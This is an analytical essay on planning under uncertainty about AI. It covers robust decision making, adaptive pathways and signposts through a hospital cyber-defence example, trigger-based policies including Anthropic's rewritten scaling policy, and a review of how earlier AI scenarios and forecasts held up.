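Three worlds are too few to show exactly where a plan breaks down. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making to test plans against hundreds or thousands of futures. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. An analysis goes roughly as follows:

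1. Analysts and decision makers agree on the goals, the options, the uncertainties and a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs each plan through many futures, each with different values for the uncertainties.
3. Statistical software searches the results for the few conditions that best separate the futures where a plan meets its goals from those where it fails.
4. The decision makers compare the plans' strengths and weaknesses, then choose one or design a better one.

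RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents these steps as a cycle, which people repeat until they settle on a robust strategy.

Most published AI scenarios describe a future and leave readers to supply a plan. Robust decision making starts with a plan, and its scenarios are the clusters of futures in which that plan fails. The hospital group might test a plan to replace only its most exposed systems against 20 uncertainties, including the number of criminals and the price of AI, and find that only two matter much. The plan might fail when AI agents can do hacking work that would take a skilled person 16 weeks and suppliers also take more than 14 days to fix a serious flaw. The group would then know to watch both the capabilities of AI agents and the speed of suppliers' fixes, which is part of society's response.

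In an early application, RAND researchers asked whether governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon tax alone or with a tax and subsidies for clean technology. They used a simulation with 30 uncertain inputs to test four strategies, including doing nothing, in 1,611 futures. The futures all matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but diverged widely after that. The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and new technology faced few barriers to spreading. The combination did best otherwise, and its regret was fairly small even where the tax alone did better. The researchers then had an algorithm search for futures that would contradict this conclusion, and it found none.

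The researchers showed how likely serious climate damage would have to be for the choice to change, just as 62.5% is the threshold for the hospitals. Nobody had to agree first on how likely the damage was. People who disagree about the future can still agree on a decision when their probabilities all fall on the same side of the threshold.

The method's main weakness is its dependence on the model. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that Anthropic's economic model calculates output without asking whether anyone can afford to buy it. Anthropic says its tool also leaves out policy responses and business cycles, and calls it a "stark simplification of a complex reality". A planner could test a plan against many futures in such a model and never discover that the plan fails when laid-off workers stop spending or a government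 changes the law.

Departments without a model can do a smaller version by hand. The Government Office for Science recommends using its five AI scenarios for stress tests, contingency plans and early warnings. It says that departments across the UK government used the previous set to stress-test policies, though its foreword gives no example of a policy that changed as a result. The Department of Health and Social Care's work with three of the current scenarios, described earlier, is a documented case. However, this kind of exercise can't identify the point at which a plan fails, because the scenarios differ in too many ways at once.

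### Planning a sequence of actions

Robust decision making can produce a plan that changes over time, but dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method from Dutch water management, starts from that idea. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes a pathways plan as a series of actions. Each action will stop being good enough at some point, called its adaptation tipping point.

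Planners first decide the minimum performance they will accept. They work out how much change the current policy can take before its performance falls below that level, and use scenarios to estimate when that much change might occur. They do the same for each alternative and join the actions into possible sequences, which they draw like the lines on a metro map. Finally, they choose a first action that keeps good later actions available, and decide what to monitor.

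A tipping point is a condition, such as one metre of sea-level rise, so when scientists revise their scenarios, only its expected date changes. The Dutch government wanted this stability because new climate scenarios in 2006 had forced it to update plans that relied on the old ones. The advantage should be even greater for AI, where scenarios can go out of date within months.

One textbook example uses an invented river that is too shallow for boats on about 29 days a year, against a target of 7. Switching to medium-sized ships would fail almost at once. Small-scale dredging would work for decades, though for less time if the climate changes a lot. Large-scale dredging or a switch to small ships would work for the whole century, but either would commit the planners to a big change before they knew they needed it. The preferred plan starts with small-scale dredging and keeps the larger measures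 in reserve.

A staged plan only works if planners can act faster than conditions change. A country that needs 10 years to raise its dykes can wait and watch a slowly rising sea. But if a hospital group needs 12 months to replace its systems and dangerous AI arrives 8 months after the first clear warning, the plan fails, however carefully the group watches for warnings. The group would have to replace its systems now, or pay for designs and contracts in advance so that it could finish sooner.

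### Signposts and triggers

A signpost is an observable fact that shows which scenario the world is moving towards. A trigger is a preset value of a signpost at which a prepared action starts.

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts that track outside conditions, such as sea level, from those that track how well a plan is doing, such as flood damage. Outside conditions tend to give earlier and clearer signals. People find damage more persuasive, but it has many causes besides those conditions. A good signpost is measurable, leaves enough time to act, rarely gives a false alarm or misses a real change, and convinces decision-makers.

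The Dutch government's Delta Programme, which prepares the country for floods and drought, set up a group of ten experts to watch for such signals. The group's first work produced an early warning that the sea might rise faster than the programme's scenarios assumed. The programme responded with more research and has not brought forward any construction, which is sensible when the signal is weak. Some of the people consulted doubted that they needed the group, since the programme already updates its plans every six years. A six-year review would be almost useless for AI, because a task time horizon that doubled every seven months would grow more than a thousandfold between reviews.

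Like the clusters of forecasting questions, signposts for AI should cover capabilities and society's response separately. If the hospital group tracked only the number of successful break-ins, it would learn about the danger only after suffering losses. Tests of AI agents would provide earlier warning, but couldn't show whether suppliers were preparing.

To track capabilities, the group could use AI agents' 50% time horizon on hacking tasks, as measured in an independent test. It expects serious trouble when that horizon reaches 16 weeks, and replacing the remaining systems takes 12 months. The table shows how much warning each possible trigger would give.

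| Trigger | Warning if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Warning if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 12 months | 21 months |
| 4 weeks | 8 months | 14 months |
| 8 weeks | 4 months | 7 months |

Only the two-week trigger leaves enough time at both speeds, and at the faster one it leaves no margin for error. If the test understated the true horizon by a factor of two, as METR warns is possible for its own measurements, the group would lose four of its 12 months.

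When the horizon reaches two weeks, the group has to decide whether to replace the remaining systems, at a cost of £30 million. The costs of the two possible mistakes are:

- **False alarm.** If suppliers turn out to be prepared, the work prevents only £15 million of damage, so the group loses £15 million. If capabilities stall soon after the trigger, it loses the whole £30 million.
- **Late alarm.** If suppliers don't prepare and the work comes too late to help, the group suffers an extra £65 million of damage. It saves the £30 million by cancelling the work, so the net loss is £35 million.

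Leaving a stall aside, and writing p for the chance that suppliers won't be prepared, the group should start work when

35p > 15(1 − p)

which means when p is above 30%. The response signpost supplies the estimate. Suppose the group thinks that suppliers who still take more than 14 days to fix a serious flaw have a 60% chance of being unprepared a year later, while faster ones have a 10% chance. The full trigger is then a hacking horizon of at least two weeks together with a typical repair time of more than 14 days. The possibility of a stall doesn't change this, because even if every false alarm cost £30 million, the group should still start work at any p above 46%.

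The rule depends heavily on what counts as a cost. If the group put the cost of a late alarm at £200 million because attacks also harm patients, it should start work whenever p was above about 7%. It would go ahead even with fast suppliers. The group would then have no reason to pay to track their repair times, because a signpost is worth paying for only if some reading of it would change what the planner does.

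The staged plan's small regrets also assumed that the trigger would work. If the trigger fails in the third world, the plan costs £95 million instead of £60 million and its regret is £45 million, more than the largest regret from acting in full. A group that doubts its ability to act on a warning has a good reason to do more now.

### Policies that wait for their scenario

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) grouped nine policy ideas by how fast and how severely AI might affect the economy. The company presented them as ideas to study, not necessarily as its own positions.

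| Scenario | Policy ideas |
|---|---|
| Nearly all scenarios | Grants for training at work; tax breaks for keeping and retraining staff; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for data centres and power lines |
| Moderate: measurable wage declines and job losses for many workers | Help for workers displaced by AI; taxes on computing power or AI output |
| Fast: possibly dramatic job losses and rising inequality | National funds that own stakes in AI; value-added taxes; a low-rate tax on business wealth |

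Training grants plausibly belong in the first group, since workers change jobs in every scenario. Faster permits for data centres are harder to justify there, because more data centres could speed up AI progress, and a government that feared the fast scenario might regret approving them. Anthropic needs data centres, which is a reason to examine the entry on permits more carefully than the others.

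The October list had no triggers. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its own framework for the United States, which uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger. At about 5%, the government would prepare, for example by giving people investment accounts. At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and retraining. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, it would need new taxes and lasting income support, though Anthropic doesn't yet recommend specific policies for that case.

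Unemployment is easy to measure and most people understand it, but it is a late signal. Anthropic criticises an existing US programme, which extends benefits when a state's unemployment is high, because its triggers can fire late and unevenly. During the pandemic, many states also took months to put emergency extensions into effect. If unemployment climbs by half a point a month and a state needs six months to prepare its payment system, the state has to start at 7% to be ready at 10%. Anthropic does allow for lead time with the investment accounts, which it wants to open before any disruption is visible because they take years to grow.

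An unemployment rate of 10% could also come from an ordinary recession. Anthropic recommends watching wages, labour force participation and labour's share of national income as well, and it wants a government unit to track AI's effects sector by sector. This would help officials tell a temporary shock from a lasting one. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse. But all of these indicators show what has already happened to workers. A capability signpost, such as the share of month-long office projects that AI can complete, could give officials earlier warning. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* pairs the economic framework with another on governing AI systems, but it uses only unemployment to separate the three levels of economic response.

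### What became of if-then commitments

AI developers have also tried triggers. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, and it would pause if it couldn't do so in time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

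Some of these triggers worked. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. But in February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" and quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

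Competition was only part of the problem. Anthropic (2026) admits that its thresholds were also far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. In the terms of the hospital example, such a trial is also too slow a signpost, because more powerful models exist by the time it ends.

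The trigger also gave the company a reason to overlook the evidence. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause, and that Anthropic itself made that judgment. Anyone who bears the losses from a false alarm but shares the harm from a late one with the rest of the world will tend to raise the alarm too late. An outside body could make the judgment instead, though it would face the same ambiguous tests.

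It is much easier to tie an action to an uncertain threshold when taking it needlessly would do little harm. Before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace a junior researcher, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. So it stopped relying on the threshold and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. If the report was unnecessary, the company wasted only some staff time, but an unnecessary pause could lose it its lead. Google DeepMind (2025) takes a similar approach to lead time, saying that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches the critical level. In April 2026 it added a new set of capability levels to track in certain domains.

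A model meets Anthropic's new threshold for AI that does AI research if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. This threshold may be no easier to apply. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is too uncertain to show whether progress has doubled, and it compares the company with its earlier pace rather than the 2018–2024 pace.

Critics disagree about how much the rewrite lost. Williams and Freund think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and earlier versions let it relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. They prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody would keep, and they value the new requirement to publish risk reports every three to six months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits Anthropic with honesty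 but concludes that it has basically given up on hard commitments. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but any company can do that, and the clarification gives outsiders no commitment to check.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that companies' published safety frameworks are becoming fuller but have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish such frameworks. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's postponed training run were new decisions. The thresholds in Amodei's proposed law would bind competitors too, but regulators would still need a way to test in time whether a model had crossed one.

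## How earlier AI scenarios have held up

Scenario writers don't claim to know which future will happen, so nobody can mark a scenario set right or wrong as if it were a forecast. Three questions can still show whether it was any good:

1. Did its range contain what happened?
2. Did it vary the factors that turned out to matter?
3. Did it change a decision?

A set of scenarios can pass the first test by covering so wide a range that it rules nothing out. It can also include the actual path of capabilities but miss how people responded, so capabilities and response need separate scores. The third question is usually the hardest to answer, because organisations rarely record what they would have done without the scenarios.

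Many AI scenarios describe 2030, but planners can already rule out a slow scenario if AI has passed the level of capability it describes, because capabilities seldom go backwards.

### The UK scenarios of 2023

Officials wrote the UK's first set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), in a hurry for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. They warned that parts of it might soon be out of date, and it wasn't published until April 2025. By the Office's later figures, the task time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every three months.

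The 2026 report lists what its writers changed. The table gives the 2023 scores for capability and use, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Use | Closest 2026 scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | Slow Burn | Use cut to 1, the lowest level the writers find plausible for 2030 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 | Open Frontier | Capability cut to 1, so that it represents a slowdown |
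| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | Transformation Economy | Use raised to 5, because widespread job losses require many firms to adopt AI |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | Take-Off | Safety cut from 4 to 1 and cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | Take-Off, which absorbed it | Augmented Growth takes its place in the set |

The writers also updated the scales, so a 3 in the old set needn't mean the same as a 3 in the new one.

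The earlier scenarios held up well on capability, with three of the five featuring very capable AI. AI Disappoints has held up worst. In that scenario, investors lose interest and look for the next big development, but the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. A crash before 2030 could still disappoint investors, but the writers now think AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint".

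The record on response is more interesting. About one in four UK firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. On these two scores, the closest match in the old set is Unpredictable Advanced AI, the only future with highly capable AI and little use. The office merged it into Take-Off because the two stories overlapped, which is reasonable for anyone mainly interested in AI that escapes control. But the merger also removed the combination of capable AI and slow adoption, the gap that planners now have to fill for themselves. (The match isn't perfect, since the old scenario is full of accidents and misuse, while firms in 2026 mostly had duller reasons for going slowly.)

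The five uncertainties were mostly the right ones, since the office kept them almost unchanged. But the first set of scenarios treated job losses as part of AI's use, so it couldn't show AI spreading widely with little change in employment. In one of those scenarios, a strong public backlash also begins once automation disrupts the workforce. In the United States, the backlash started before any large loss of jobs and was mostly about data centres' use of electricity and water.

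The first set of scenarios deliberately left out a largely favourable future, because most of the experts consulted thought governments would have to act to get one. That made the set a poor test of policies whose main drawback is a lost benefit, such as a ban on AI in schools. The office does not name any policy that the scenarios changed.

### The OECD's lower scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues based the OECD's four scenarios on evidence up to October 2025. In the lower two scenarios, the AI of 2030 does tasks that take people hours or at most days. About a year after that evidence ended, both already look too low for mathematics and programming. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours by February 2026.

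Scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems whose answers software can check, show how fast AI improved. The OECD paper put the best score at 20% in 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) gives 40% for the end of 2025 and 94% for September 2026, and reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

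The slowdown scenario still fairly describes other work. OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on research tasks of about 16 minutes, and people still have to review important decisions. A care home planning for robots could keep both lower scenarios, while a software company should assume that AI has already reached those levels.

One problem is that the OECD defined its stall scenario by a level of ability. A scenario defined this way becomes outdated once AI passes that level, even though progress could still stop soon afterward. Writers could avoid this by defining a stall as no further progress after the date someone reads the report.

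The paper mostly leaves out society's response, so it has few predictions about that response to check. The UK's 2026 report cites it, which shows that it had some influence on other scenario writers but doesn't show that it affected a decision.

### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote an imagined history of 2022, then continued year by year to 2026, treating the earlier years as fact. The scenario is a single storyline, so it has no range to test, but its details are easy to check.

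Kokotajlo's scenario was remarkably accurate about capabilities. In it, developers by 2025 focus less on making models bigger and more on having them run longer before they answer, and in 2026 AI assistants start doing serious paid work. Both predictions are close to what happened, but Kokotajlo expected developers to train assistants on games, with the negotiation game Diplomacy as the breakthrough in 2025. Developers instead used problems in mathematics, coding and web research, and a good Diplomacy system had already appeared in 2022 (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo).

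Society's response was harder to predict. Kokotajlo was right that AI would have no visible effect on economic growth by 2026. His scenario also included a fight over chips between the United States and China, although Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that American export controls came in late 2022, not in 2024 as he had predicted. Chatbots spread further than he expected, and new chip factories took longer to build.

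The largest miss was the story's political prediction that by 2026 AI propaganda would have helped split the internet into four territories, each with its own censorship. Kokotajlo told Collier that this was probably just wrong, perhaps because technology companies became less willing to push political views through moderation. But Kokotajlo is unsure even of that, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

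The technical steps were probably easier to foresee because each was an obvious thing to try with the previous year's tools, whereas a social network's use of AI depends on things like who buys the company.

Kokotajlo challenged anyone who counted such errors against the story to produce an equally detailed and more accurate one from 2021. That is a fair way to compare forecasters, but a ministry reading the story in 2021 would have wanted to know whether to prepare for what it described. Preparing for AI assistants would have been right, but money spent on defences against a flood of propaganda would be much harder to justify now. People also go back to a story like this because so much of it came true, and they rarely reread the ones that went wrong.

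### *AI 2027* and its moving verdict

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wanted *AI 2027* (2025) to be as accurate as possible. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later. Eli Lifland, one of the five writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they aimed for the most plausible story at that level of detail.

They graded the first year themselves in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February.

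| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US developer's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they estimated that the measures they could count were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That number depends on the weighting. They averaged across categories, but the mean of the individual predictions was 75%, because nearly half of those were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Coding time horizons were either slightly ahead or a third too slow, depending on which of two trajectories one used. (The writers had published a graph with an error in it.)

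In January, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported that the team had pushed back its forecast for AI that programs autonomously to the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In November, METR reported that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research. From that report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company in 2027 would probably rather keep its AI researchers than the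 best human ones.

In February, AI's contribution to AI research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. An outside review on the blog Second Thoughts called it the most important part of the forecast and said it was moving at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo replied that the team had mainly lowered its estimate of where things stood in early 2025, and that the slope was about right. Nine months later, a related measure was ahead of the scenario. But that result relies on METR's estimate for one company, which ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace for the total speed-up, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence. A planner who dropped the scenario in February would have had reason to restore it by November, and might drop it again if the estimate falls.

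The scenario was right that general-purpose assistants would struggle to find users in 2025 while coding agents began to change programmers' work. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes a similar split and reports disappointing results from a trial that let people buy Walmart's goods through OpenAI's chatbot. AI revenue grew faster than in the scenario, whose largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's annual revenue that month at around $65 billion.

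Restraint also came earlier than *AI 2027* depicted. OpenAI paused some of its training in September 2026, while the scenario's characters don't decide whether to slow down until October 2027. The pause was a much smaller step than the restrictions in the "slowdown" ending, but a reader of the scenario could easily have assumed that no such step would come before a crisis.

The scenario reached people in power, though whether it changed any decision is unknown. Antena 3 mentions that US vice-president JD Vance seemed to allude to it in an interview about competition with China.

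### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd's review covers forecasts more than scenarios, but it shows more clearly who was wrong and by how much. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Reality |
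|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI's first solution to an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
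| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Growth and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were more optimistic than most but still far too low. One reason Todd gives is misjudging how scores grow. On a steady exponential path, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so anyone who added the same number of points each year would forecast too low.

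Todd chose which questions to discuss, so they are not a random sample. Several concern mathematics and code, where progress has been fastest. The questions come mainly from an article Todd wrote in March 2025, a forecasting panel Todd joined that August, and a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. Respondents were also nearly right on most of the other tests, though they expected 62% on a set of hacking tasks where AI reached 82%. AI Futures Project adds that survey respondents overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, at 88% against 81%, and predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned. The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI progress is therefore too strong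 for 2025, even if it fits mathematics in 2026 very well.

### Do the two kinds of error run in opposite directions?

Forecasts of AI capability were mostly too low, but so were forecasts of revenue and of AI's use at work. Forecasts of growth and employment were about right. The clearest overestimates of change were the propaganda and the chip factories in Kokotajlo's 2021 story. This record doesn't support a simple rule that planners should raise their forecasts of capability and lower their forecasts of effects on society.

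Some responses may have come earlier than others because customers can start paying for AI on their own, while a new factory or a divided internet needs many organisations to act together. But this explanation comes after the fact and covers only a handful of examples. Revenue is also an awkward measure of society's response, because it depends on how good the systems are as well as how willing people are to use them.

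The forecasts of growth may have been accurate because two errors cancelled out. Someone who expected slower progress in AI, but a larger effect from each advance, could have correctly predicted "no large effect by 2026". The review on Second Thoughts offers some support for this, describing AI revenue as extremely high for such a young technology but low compared with what benchmark scores seem to imply. Conditional forecasts could separate the two errors, and Karger and colleagues' survey will eventually provide some evidence. For now, a correct forecast that nothing unusual would happen to the economy is weak evidence of skill, because such forecasts are right in most years.

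There are also fewer independent cases here than there seem to be. Kokotajlo was the lead writer of two of the four scenario exercises, and the other two describe 2030. Many of the low forecasts also share a cause. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his own forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other people reasoned the same way, a hundred low forecasts are closer to one shared mistake than to a hundred separate ones. If progress had slowed again, the same people's forecasts might have been too high.

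### How often to revise a scenario set

Capability scenarios seem to need review at least once a year, though the interval depends on how far apart their capability levels are. If each scenario has a time horizon ten times as long as the one below it, AI crosses the gap in 3.3 doublings. That takes 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 13 months if it doubles every four. The UK went more than two years between sets of scenarios and had to turn a middling scenario into a slow one.

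Society's response to AI changes at an uneven pace. An annual review is enough to track the share of US businesses using AI, which rises by several points a year. But OpenAI's pause, the companies' accord with President Trump and Anthropic's delay all came within about three months, so planners should also review the response after any event of that size.

The AI Futures Project plans to update its forecasts every quarter. This suits probabilities, but a hospital group that rewrote its plans with each update would have slowed down in January, sped up in spring and rushed in November. It could instead keep the same scenarios for a year, update their probabilities each quarter, and rewrite the scenarios early only if AI passes the capability level in the slowest one. Under that rule, the OECD's stall scenario would have needed replacing in February 2026, four months after its evidence cutoff.
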